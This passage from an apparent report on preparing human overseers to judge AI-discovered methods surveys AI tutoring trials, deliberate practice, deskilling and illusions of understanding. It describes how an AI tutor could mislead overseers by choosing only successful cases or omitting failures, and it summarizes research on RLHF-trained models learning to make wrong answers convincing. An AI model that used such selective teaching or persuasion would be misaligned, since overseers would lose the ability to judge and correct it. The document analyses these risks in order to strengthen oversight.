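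This is mostly good news for AI tutors, since software can check steps and withhold answers without understanding the student deeply. It's less reassuring for overseers, because the chess experiments on inflexibility suggest that an expert's main obstacle may be a familiar idea, and ordinary tutoring is weak at finding and removing such ideas. An AI tutor would have to do this better than most human tutors.

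### Trials of AI tutors

KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a 2023 trial in which Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared an AI tutor with a well-designed physics class. Fewer than 200 students took part. For one topic, the researchers randomly assigned students either to go to class or to stay in their rooms with a tutor built on ChatGPT, and the groups swapped for the next topic. On both topics, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time.

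The researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions and the feedback notes that Kestin planned to use in class. They told it to write only a few sentences at a time, reveal one step per message and encourage students to try first. So the trial shows that an AI can deliver a lesson a physicist has prepared, but it didn't test whether the AI could prepare one itself. The tests came at the end of each session, so they didn't measure retention.

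*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen without such preparation. The study involved nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey and ran over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised mathematics with their textbooks and notes, some with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

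The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, its users scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The version with hints raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores, but it produced no comparable gain on the exam. An organisation could therefore overestimate what its overseers had learned if it assessed them while an AI was still helping them.

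An ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards (effect size 0.28), and may also have done better a week later (0.21, p = 0.068). Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, because the effect falls to 0.15 when students who admitted breaking the rules are excluded. The average effect across 14 other experiments was 0.19.

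Judging by the chat logs, results may differ because students used the AI in different ways. Students who had the AI write for them got much higher marks than the comparison group on the first essay (1.50), but slightly lower marks on an unaided essay a week later (−0.14). Those who used it mainly for explanations kept most of their advantage on the tests. But students chose how to use the AI, and only about seven of them delegated the work entirely, so this is weak evidence by itself. It fits Bastani and colleagues' result and VanLehn's finding about human tutors, that students learn when they do the reasoning themselves.

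*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues at the company Handshake AI, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI and human tutors. It tested 2,383 people on questions modelled on the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. Participants spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, on a video call with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. The AI tutors planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems with little guidance.

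People with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than those with no tutor, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. They gained 0.58 points less than people with a human tutor, with an uncertainty range from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. That range falls within the margin of about four points that the researchers treated as equivalent, though they could not establish equivalence for the verbal section alone. The statistical test also had only 1.59 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information supports a result. This is probably because a few human tutors taught many of the sessions, so a different set of tutors might have done better or worse.

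In these trials, students had set aside time to learn. In a two-year randomised trial at 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low studied what happens when an AI tutor is simply available. Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on the website Khan Academy, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, one click away. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Khan Academy practice achieves without an AI tutor. The typical pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

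Overseers would presumably be more motivated, but the medical students were also motivated and seldom asked questions. A busy specialist who thinks they understand a method has little reason to ask, so a tutor for overseers should probably start the questioning itself.

### Do experts benefit?

There is much less evidence about professionals, and it is mixed. Contractor and Reyes describe a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. They also describe an experiment in which software developers used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library and then scored substantially worse on an unaided test. The developers resemble overseers more closely than the lawyers do, because they had general skill and were learning something new from a system that could do the task for them.

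*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies of surgical training with 268 participants. Experts rated participants tutored by AI slightly higher than those taught by experts, but the reviewers had little certainty in this result. The AI group also reported more extraneous cognitive load.

Adapting the lesson to each learner may help experienced people less than beginners. The Hechinger Report describes a 2026 trial with Taiwanese students learning the programming language Python. All had the same AI tutor, but for some it also adapted the order and difficulty of the problems. Beginners gained more from this, while students with Python experience did just as well with a fixed order. Experienced students may be able to fill the gaps a fixed order leaves, or the system may have been worse at judging what they needed. *The Path to Conversational AI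 Tutors* (2026) doubts that even specially trained models can consistently determine what instruction a student needs without human oversight.

### A tutor for superhuman ideas

Kim and colleagues propose that AI models do the teaching, an approach they call *agentic interpretability*. Interpretability is the study of how AI models work, usually by inspecting their internal workings. Under this proposal, the model takes part through a long conversation, in which it learns what the person knows and where they are confused, and offers help without waiting for a question. The person also comes to understand the model better.

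The tutor would teach within what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the *zone of proximal development*, the tasks that a person cannot yet do alone but can do with guidance. For the proof step with nine inequalities, a specialist's lesson could begin with the unfamiliar group, while a beginner's would have to start with combining two inequalities.

Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with complex positional play, the system could build puzzles from what the player already knew and introduce the new concept gradually.

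Since people have no word for a concept that only a machine uses, the tutor might need to supply one. Kim and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and others that adds new words to a language model's vocabulary. "Machine good", for example, would mean what the model counts as a good answer, which may differ from what people mean by "good". A tutor might label a chess concept "super_chess_37". The player could then ask whether a position still counts as super_chess_37 after a pawn moves, without describing the whole idea each time.

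A new word makes an idea easier to discuss but doesn't explain it. Unlike "grandparent" in the experiment with disguised family relations, "super_chess_37" would bring nothing to mind at first. The person and the model could also use the word for weeks while meaning slightly different things by it. Kim and colleagues suggest checking whether the person can predict how the model would classify new cases.

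Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment with learners. The trials so far show that AI can tutor people in material that other people already understand. In Schut and colleagues' study, grandmasters probably learned something from AlphaZero's solutions, but they had no conversation with the model. Nobody has yet had a model teach a superhuman concept through dialogue and measured what the learner gained.

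Even a fully cooperative model might fail at this. Kim and colleagues point out that models often can't correctly explain their own behaviour, much as native speakers can produce correct sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar. If AlphaZero could talk, it might play a brilliant move and then explain it fluently and sincerely, but wrongly. Kim and colleagues hope the person and the model could work out the reasons together by testing hypothetical cases. That would help most where the model's behaviour is reliable and only its explanation is in doubt, as in chess.

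### When the system on trial writes the lesson

In the AI tutoring trials, humans other than the learners already knew the material. Kestin gave the tutor the solutions, and Northcutt and colleagues had former GRE question writers prepare the tests, which were kept from the tutors. With AI-discovered knowledge, the tutor may be the only one that understands the lesson. If the lesson is about a method in the AI's own plan, the tutor may also have something to gain from what the learner believes.

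It could mislead people without a single false statement. Suppose an AI has found a way to schedule repairs on a power grid that works nine times out of ten and fails when demand is unusually high. If an overseer studies 20 past cases chosen at random, the probability of seeing at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If the tutor picks the cases, that probability can be zero. Every case would be genuine and every explanation correct, so someone who checked the lesson line by line would find nothing wrong. This can happen even if the tutor intends no harm, since successes are the natural examples to teach from.

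Adapting to the learner makes omissions harder to detect. A good tutor often leaves out exceptions the learner isn't ready for, as teaching within the zone of proximal development requires. An overseer can't tell from the lesson whether the tutor has postponed an exception or hidden it. An AI tutor that can identify exactly what the overseer doesn't understand can also predict which flaws they are unlikely to notice.

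Trust is another problem. If an AI taught fifty accurate lessons on established engineering, the overseer would reasonably come to rely on it. But accuracy on lessons that people can check is weaker evidence about a lesson they can't check, especially if the AI can tell which is which. Some of the trust might also come from the AI's patience and encouragement, which are not evidence of accuracy.

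Finally, an overseer who learned a method only from the AI is no longer an independent check on the AI. If the AI is wrong about where the method works, its plan and the overseer's assessment of the plan will probably be wrong in the same way. The overseer might even be more confident than someone who never had the lesson.

Kim and colleagues accept much of this. They think directly inspecting a model's internals may work better when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. But they argue that most advanced models are cooperative enough for people to learn a lot from them now, before deception becomes a more serious problem.

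They also think conversation could help expose a deceptive model. Researchers could change parts of the model's internal workings while it explained itself, then compare the explanation with the effects of the changes. A lying model would have to keep its answers consistent with this evidence over many questions. This is a reasonable way to catch false statements, though it is also untested. It would work less well against omissions, because a tutor that never mentions high demand makes no claim about it that could conflict with the evidence.

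Refusing to learn from the AI also has drawbacks. If nobody else understands the method, an overseer who avoids the lesson must either accept the plan without understanding it or reject it and possibly lose something valuable. Overseers need a way to use the lessons without depending on them entirely.

### Checking the teacher

Asking another company's AI tutor to look for omissions helps only if the two tutors miss different things. Suppose each has a 20% chance of omitting an important exception. If their omissions are independent, the chance that both leave it out is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they tend to miss the same things, the chance could be almost 20%. The second tutor will probably be more useful if it looks for cases where the method fails instead of teaching the lesson again.

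The tutors may disagree, and the overseer may be unable to tell which is right. A disagreement is still useful if it identifies a specific case that someone can test. But a second tutor much weaker than the first may not understand the method well enough to find where the method fails, and one as strong as the first may be just as hard to trust.

Evidence from outside any AI's control is better where it exists. For the power grid, engineers could draw past cases at random from their own records and check whether the method would have worked. Random selection counters selective examples, but finding rare failures takes many cases. If the method fails once in a hundred cases, the overseer needs 299 random cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The records also have to show what would have happened under the new method, and they may not cover conditions like those in which the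 AI plans to use it.

People can also check a lesson before the overseer sees it. Google and the education company Eedi tried this in 2025 with 165 British students aged 13 to 15. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, an AI called LearnLM wrote replies to students, and human tutors approved or edited each one before sending it. Students who had this help solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students taught by human tutors alone.

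*Verified, not generated* (2026) gives another reason for checking AI explanations in advance. Otherwise, students have to work out for themselves whether to believe an explanation, which the paper calls a *judgement burden*. University students in the study said they were more willing to use material labelled as expert-verified, and that they still examined it critically.

In both cases, the checkers knew the subject. With superhuman material, a checker can confirm the familiar parts of a lesson but may have no independent way to judge the new step, which is the part that most needs checking. A label such as "verified by experts" could then lead people to trust claims that no expert could assess. It would be safer to mark which statements someone has confirmed and how, and which still depend on the AI's word.

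The AI could still do much of the teaching. A number theorist studying the Riemann proof could learn the established theory from an AI tutor and check it against textbooks. They could then compare the tutor's account of the new step with the verified code. An overseer of the repair plan has no such code and would need engineers to supply the cases that show where the method stops working.

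## Can practice build judgement when the AI marks the answers?

A lesson can explain a new method, but an overseer also has to use it on cases the lesson didn't cover. People usually get better at this by practising and finding out where they went wrong. With AI-discovered knowledge, the AI may have to provide the corrections.

### What counts as deliberate practice?

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993) distinguishes work and play from *deliberate practice*, which is designed to improve a particular weakness, with feedback and repetition. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, perhaps one or two of which test a given weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the batter can face several hundred. People at work also tend to stay with methods they trust, because mistakes have serious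 consequences.

Long experience alone therefore leaves room for improvement. Ericsson and colleagues cite typesetters with about ten years in the job who improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks when their employer offered a bonus. (Some of that may have been effort they had been holding back.)

Their own study compared 30 violin students in Berlin. Professors thought ten of them could become international soloists, ten were good students from the same department, and ten were training mainly to teach. Over a week recorded in diaries, the first two groups practised alone for 24.3 hours on average and the future teachers for 9.3. By the students' own estimates, the best had practised for 7,410 hours by the age of 18, the good students for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420.

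*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. This time the interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, and the students didn't know there were groups. The best students averaged 8,224 hours of practice by age 18, the good students 9,844 and the less accomplished 4,558. Practice separated the weakest group from the other two, but not the best from the good. Practice accounted for 26% of the differences among the students, down from 48% in the original study.

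*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants. Practice explained 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. The figure for professions is the most relevant to overseers but the least reliable, since it rests on seven results from 321 people. The pooled result (p = 0.62) is compatible with a true share of about 6%.

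These percentages describe differences between people and don't show how much practice helps any one of them. If all surgeons trained for the same number of hours, hours could explain none of the differences between them, even though nobody could operate without training.

Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reply that the meta-analysis counted many activities that were not deliberate practice, such as competitions. Their definition requires a well-qualified teacher to choose the task for the individual learner, using techniques already known to work. They call practice with clear goals but no such teacher *purposeful practice*, and simply doing the job *naive practice*. They put the share at 14% for the full set of studies and 29% after removing those that failed their criteria. Correcting for measurement error raised it to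 61%, but that figure depends on how much error one assumes the records contain.

The definition of deliberate practice has changed, however. Macnamara and Maitra quote papers in which Ericsson requires a teacher and others in which learners may design their own practice. The 1993 study measured all solitary practice. When Macnamara and Maitra asked separately about practice designed by a teacher, it explained no more of the differences in skill than solitary practice did. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, question whether the theory can be tested.

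For an overseer, the strict definition of deliberate practice matters more than the percentages. Violin teachers can draw on centuries of experience, but nobody has established techniques for teaching a method that an AI found last month, so practising it is purposeful practice at best.

### When can experts trust their intuition?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long held opposing views of intuition, Kahneman studying its errors and Klein its successes. In 2009 they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice and good feedback to learn them. An experienced fire commander may sense that a building is about to collapse because there are probably early signs. A stock trader has much less to learn from, because prices already reflect public information.

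Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone meets these conditions, since a skilled intuition and a lucky guess feel the same. People can also meet them for one part of a job but not another. Auditors, for example, may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

Overseers' tasks differ just as widely:

| Task | Is the environment regular? | Does useful feedback arrive? |
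|---|---|---|
| Judging a position in chess or Go | Yes, the rules are fixed | Yes, from the result or a strong program |
| Judging whether a proof step is valid | Yes | Yes, from a proof checker |
| Reviewing routine output, such as scans | Mostly | Only if someone follows up the cases |
| Judging a ten-year plan | Weakly | Years later, mixed with other causes |
| Spotting a rare failure | Perhaps | Too seldom to learn much from |

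Practice with a proof checker could teach a mathematician to predict which steps will pass, but not to judge whether the theorem matches what people meant to prove.

Rare failures may have reliable warning signs that nobody sees often enough to learn. If one case in 1,000 goes wrong and an overseer reviews 20 a day, they will see about five failures in a working year. If they need 50 examples to learn the signs, that takes ten years, and the AI will have changed long before then. This fits the meta-analysis, in which practice explained 24% of the differences in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, but only 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency.

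Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. The predictions came true because the physician examined patients' tongues by hand without washing between them, and so infected them. An overseer's decisions can also distort the evidence. For example, an overseer who rejects every plan of a certain kind will never learn how many of them would have worked.

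### Training against chess computers

Chess meets both conditions and supplies the best historical evidence on practising against a machine. Shops in Western Europe began selling chess computers in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get them until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this gap to study about 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

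Access to the computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points, a small gain that would make someone about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent. The benefit of training is probably larger, because the researchers knew only where players lived, not who used a computer. Ratings in the two regions had followed similar trends before 1977. Western players pulled ahead while only they had computers, and the gap closed after 1989.

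The timing alone would be weak evidence, because much else changed in the Soviet Union around 1989. But the benefit went mainly to players weaker than the best computer on sale, even when Gaessler and Piezunka compared players in the same region and year. Players in countries with fewer chess events also gained more, which suggests that the computers were substituting for human partners. A direct measure of move quality improved too, but not clearly enough to rule out chance.

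Better chess engines may still help weaker players most. In late 2020, neural-network methods greatly improved the free engines. By the end of 2021, the share of drawn games had risen by about four percentage points, while ratings had hardly changed. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) explain that ratings compare players with one another, so an improvement that everyone shares may not show up in them. Ben-Moshe and Genesove interpret the results as consistent with gains at every level and larger gains for lower-rated players. The pandemic disrupted chess in the same months, so the cause is hard to isolate.

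The early computers also left a gap in players' training. Players with access to them were less likely to win after an opponent's blunder, which Gaessler and Piezunka defined as a move among the worst 10%. People blunder when they are tired or distracted, and the machines blundered less often, so players who trained with them had less practice at exploiting such mistakes. Similarly, an overseer who studies only an AI's best work could become good at following sophisticated plans but remain poor at catching crude mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that an AI might train people better if it occasionally made human-like errors.

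### A marker that may be wrong

In a game against a chess computer, the rules decided who won, but when an AI marks an overseer's judgement of a plan, the overseer gets the AI's opinion instead of an actual result.

The simplest kind of mark is a preference. Suppose an overseer chooses plan B, but the AI gives plan A a 62% chance of success and plan B 58%. The overseer learns that they chose wrongly, but not whether they misjudged the cost, overlooked a risk or gave too much weight to something true. A violin teacher would diagnose the error and set an exercise for it. The overseer has to find the error alone, and may settle on a wrong explanation that happens to fit. If the marks are reliable, it would help to change one feature of the plan at a time and ask for new marks.

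The AI's marks won't always be right, and an unreliable marker does more harm than just adding noise to the scores. Suppose an AI marks 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and is right about 950 of them. An overseer who has learned to predict the AI's answers perfectly gets full marks but catches none of its 50 errors. A second overseer judges independently and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the AI is. This overseer catches 45 of the 50 errors, but the AI marks all 45 of those answers wrong. It also correctly marks 95 other answers wrong, so the second overseer scores only 86%.

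| | Score from the AI | True accuracy | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the AI | 100% | 95% | 0 of 50 |
| Judges independently | 86% | 90% | 45 of 50 |

The first overseer is more accurate but useless as a check on the AI. The second is wrong more often, but anyone who reviewed this person's 140 disagreements with the AI would find nearly all of its errors. Further practice could make the second overseer less useful as a check, because the AI marks all 140 disagreements as wrong, so the overseer has as much reason to abandon the 45 good objections as the 95 bad ones.

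How much it matters that an AI marks the answers depends on how often the AI is wrong. Strong chess programs are so much better than people that a player who agrees with them is usually right. But an organisation appoints an overseer because it thinks the AI might be wrong, and if the same AI marks the practice, the overseer learns to miss the errors that the AI misses.

### Other sources of marks

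Known outcomes avoid this problem because they don't depend on the AI's opinion. A hospital can give a radiologist old scans for which surgery later settled the diagnosis. Outcomes are scarcer and harder to interpret for plans. A sound plan can fail through bad luck, and records seldom show how rejected plans would have turned out.

Planting errors is a quicker way to get known answers. Someone changes one step of a sound plan so that it no longer works, and the overseer has to find the change. Airport security software does something similar when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. Planted errors make rare failures common enough to practise on, and they can include crude errors that a strong AI seldom makes.

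With superhuman material, it may be hard to know whether a planted error is actually wrong. A proof checker can confirm that a changed step fails, and a chess program can confirm that a changed position defeats the plan. In fields without such tools, people can safely plant errors only in the parts of a plan they understand, so overseers get no practice on the new parts. Overseers may also learn to recognise the style of whoever plants the errors. And if half of the practice cases contain a fault, overseers may see faults that aren't there when they return to a job where only one case in 1,000 has one.

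Unlike the other two sources, the AI's own evaluation is instant and almost unlimited. A sensible schedule might use it for most of the practice, in areas where known outcomes have shown it to be reliable. Overseers would write down an answer and a reason before seeing the AI's. Their results on a smaller set of cases with independently known answers would then show whether they were improving. This set should include some cases that the AI got wrong, because overseers can practise being right when the AI is wrong only on those cases.

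### Keeping what was learned

An overseer may need a method months after practising it. *Self-testing* (trying to recall material instead of rereading it) and *spaced review* (returning to it at intervals) both slow forgetting.

Judging study methods by how much people remember the same day can lead to choosing the worse one. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students either study a passage in four short periods or study it in one and try to recall it in the other three. Five minutes later, the students who had only studied remembered more of it (83% against 71%), but a week later they remembered less (40% against 61%).

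The benefit extends to doctors. In a 2009 trial, Douglas Larsen and colleagues had hospital residents take repeated tests, with feedback, on one topic and reread a review sheet on another. More than six months later, they scored 39% on topics they had been tested on and 26% on those they had reread, an effect size of 0.91. In 2025, David Price and colleagues reported a much larger trial of more than 26,000 American family physicians. Physicians who saw questions repeated at intervals went on to answer 58% of them correctly, compared with 43% for those who didn't (effect size 0.62). On different questions about the same points, the scores were 58% and 52% (effect size 0.26).

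The second comparison is closer to judging new cases, and its effect is less than half as large. An overseer who keeps reviewing the same examples may therefore remember the examples better than the method, so each review should use new cases where possible.

Other doctors had checked the answers to the doctors' questions. Self-testing helps people remember an answer whether or not it is correct, so if the AI's answer key contains an error, a well-designed review schedule will help overseers remember the error. Overseers should recheck the key whenever new outcomes arrive, and review the corrected items first.

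### Can AI assistance wear skill away?

Students who practise with an unrestricted chatbot can do worse on a later exam, perhaps because they never learned the material. Their results don't show whether people lose skills they already have.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors use a camera to search the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

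The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

The study had no comparison group of centres that never got the tool, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were examined. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

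Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so if the effect is real, a change of habit seems more likely than forgetting. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention from tasks the tool does well to others, such as exposing the whole surface of the colon. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmless as long as people keep the abilities they need when the tool fails. Another letter, printed beside theirs, cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes across the screen less and mistook more normal tissue for growths when an AI was marking the screen.

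In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating. They add that if exposure to AI makes doctors perform worse without it, some trials will have exaggerated AI's benefits, because the same doctors may also treat the comparison group. Other data suggest no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, describes the study's results as a "reassuring signal" and as evidence that doctors learn from the tool over time.

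Contractor and Reyes (2026) described lower unaided scores, but these are weaker evidence about established skill because the students had chosen to delegate their essays and the software developers were still learning the library they were tested on.

The evidence isn't strong enough to predict how fast an overseer's judgement would fade, but the remedy van de Sande and colleagues propose requires little effort compared with the risk. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people do with and without it. An organisation that measures only combined performance would not notice a decline in people's own performance until the AI failed.

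### How many hours would it take?

The violinists practised in sessions that averaged 80 minutes, and Ericsson and colleagues argue that people can sustain such effort for only a limited time each day. An overseer with other duties might manage one session every working day. That would take a sixth of a 40-hour week, or about 307 hours over a year of 46 working weeks.

How much an overseer can learn in those hours depends on the method. Suppose learning to judge one new method takes 60 practice cases at ten minutes each, or ten hours. Five half-hour reviews bring the first-year total to 12.5 hours, and keeping the method fresh takes one hour a year after that. These figures are guesses, and a method as broad as the one in the Riemann proof would need far more time.

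On these figures, an overseer could learn 24 methods in the first year. At 20 a year, new methods take 250 hours annually, and the time spent reviewing old ones grows by 20 hours a year. By the fourth year the total is 310 hours, which fills the schedule. After that, the overseer has to learn fewer new methods or let old ones lapse.

If each of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October needed 12.5 hours of practice, covering them all would use up a year's practice time for more than 15 overseers. Most of those results will never appear in a plan that someone has to judge, so an organisation could wait until an AI proposes to use a method before anyone practises it. But the overseer would then need ten hours of practice before deciding, which would take eight working days at one session a day. Someone would first have to find 60 cases with reliable marks.

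## How can anyone tell that an overseer has understood?

People are poor judges of how well they understand something, so asking an overseer whether they understand an AI's method is the easiest check but an unreliable one. After ten hours of practice, they may feel ready to judge plans that use the method. But a lesson can make overseers more confident and more willing to approve plans without making them better at telling good plans from bad ones.

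### The feeling of understanding

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from one to seven, how well they understood how 48 things, such as zips and can openers, work. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain the items. Their initial overestimate is called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

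The illusion of explanatory depth seems robust. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three studies with 607 people. Feeling powerful made participants more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion. Other researchers have found it in experts. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes that scientists may not differ much from everyone else.

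*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests a less damning interpretation, in which people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. For example, someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. On this account, people judge their own knowledge correctly but answer an easier question than the one the researcher meant. This would still be a problem for an organisation, because an overseer who can apply an AI's method might sincerely say that they understand it without knowing where it fails.

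People can also feel they learned more from the class that taught them less. In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard compared two ways of teaching the same introductory physics. According to the Harvard Gazette, half the students attended polished lectures while the other half worked actively on the material, and the groups swapped for a later class. Students were randomly assigned to their starting groups. They felt they had learned more from the lectures, but they scored higher on a 12-question test after the active classes. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute this mismatch partly to the extra effort of active learning, which students apparently took as a sign that they were learning badly.

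Medical students, by contrast, felt they learned more from active sessions in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial in which each group tried both methods. The researchers suggest that advanced students may be better at judging their own learning. If so, that's encouraging for overseers, who are more advanced still. But the survey also asked whether students enjoyed the sessions and wanted other courses taught the same way, so the ratings may partly show that they liked the sessions.

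Doing well during training is better evidence than a feeling, but it can mislead too. *Learning versus performance* (2015), by Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork, reviews decades of research on learning movements and words. It reports that people sometimes improve during practice without learning anything that lasts. The students who reread a passage, for example, remembered more after five minutes but less after a week. People can also learn without visibly improving during practice. Soderstrom and Bjork add that people often judge how much they will retain by how well they perform in training.

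### Borrowed understanding

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI could make these errors worse in science. People rely on others who know more, and they easily mistake access to that knowledge for their own understanding. In one experiment, people who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, though they had learned nothing about it. In others, people overestimated their knowledge after searching the internet or using an AI's help to answer test questions.

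Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions that could follow. Scientists whose AI model predicts something accurately may believe they can explain it, which is the illusion of explanatory depth again. In the *illusion of exploratory breadth*, scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis, but they are considering only those that AI tools can test. In the *illusion of objectivity*, they believe the tools have no point of view, although the tools reflect the data they were trained on and the people who developed them. An overseer could fall for all three. For example, someone who has checked every risk on an AI's list might believe they have checked every risk there is, or treat the AI's ranking of those risks as neutral.

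Their article is an argument, not an experiment. They cite fairly direct evidence for the first illusion, but the other two are predictions about what would happen to science if AI tools came to dominate it. They don't oppose using AI, and think the risks may be low for tasks a researcher could do unaided.

Shiffrin and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, extend the worry to scientists in general, and add that people may mistake a trusted source's shallow explanation for a deep one. Two replies from September 2026 focus more on remedies. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and doubts that scientists who know this have an illusion of understanding. Heck recommends stating predictions in advance and turning explanations into formal models, since both make failures visible. Bachmann,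 van Maanen and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t forget the world outside the lab*, blame researchers for assuming that their results hold outside controlled conditions, and recommend working on more applied problems.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after seeing explanations of it, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding AI-written explanations to pictures of how an AI reached its decisions raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust. Chromik's results suggest that such ratings could rise even if people had learned nothing they could use.

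### Learning to approve

An overseer who feels they understand a method will probably approve more plans that use it, which is good if the extra plans are sound. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that people can be led to approve the wrong plans. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI model to produce answers that people rate highly.

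The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They rewarded answers using models that predicted human judgements, and rewarded programs for passing two simple tests like those people write when they check code. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. Their approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the training, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

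Wrong answers became more convincing after training. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a second. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators spent at least as long on the later answers, so they hadn't become lazier. Some of the faulty programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

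These models were small and are now long out of date, and the time limits were tight. The result also depended on the reward, since the model misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly. But training an AI tutor on how satisfied overseers were with its lessons would similarly reward it for being convincing. Replacing the overseers' ratings with those of AI judges might not help, because such judges badly misrated the explanations of circuit tests.

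### Two lessons with the same approval rate

*Signal detection theory* distinguishes between how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to spot an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

Suppose an overseer gets some impression of how sound each proposal is, and accepts it if the impression is strong enough. Sound proposals usually make a better impression than flawed ones, but the two overlap. The *discrimination index*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the gap between the average impressions, measured in standard deviations:

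$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of sound proposals that the overseer accepts, and $F$ is the share of flawed ones. The function $z$ converts a share to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. An overseer who accepts sound and flawed proposals at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is.

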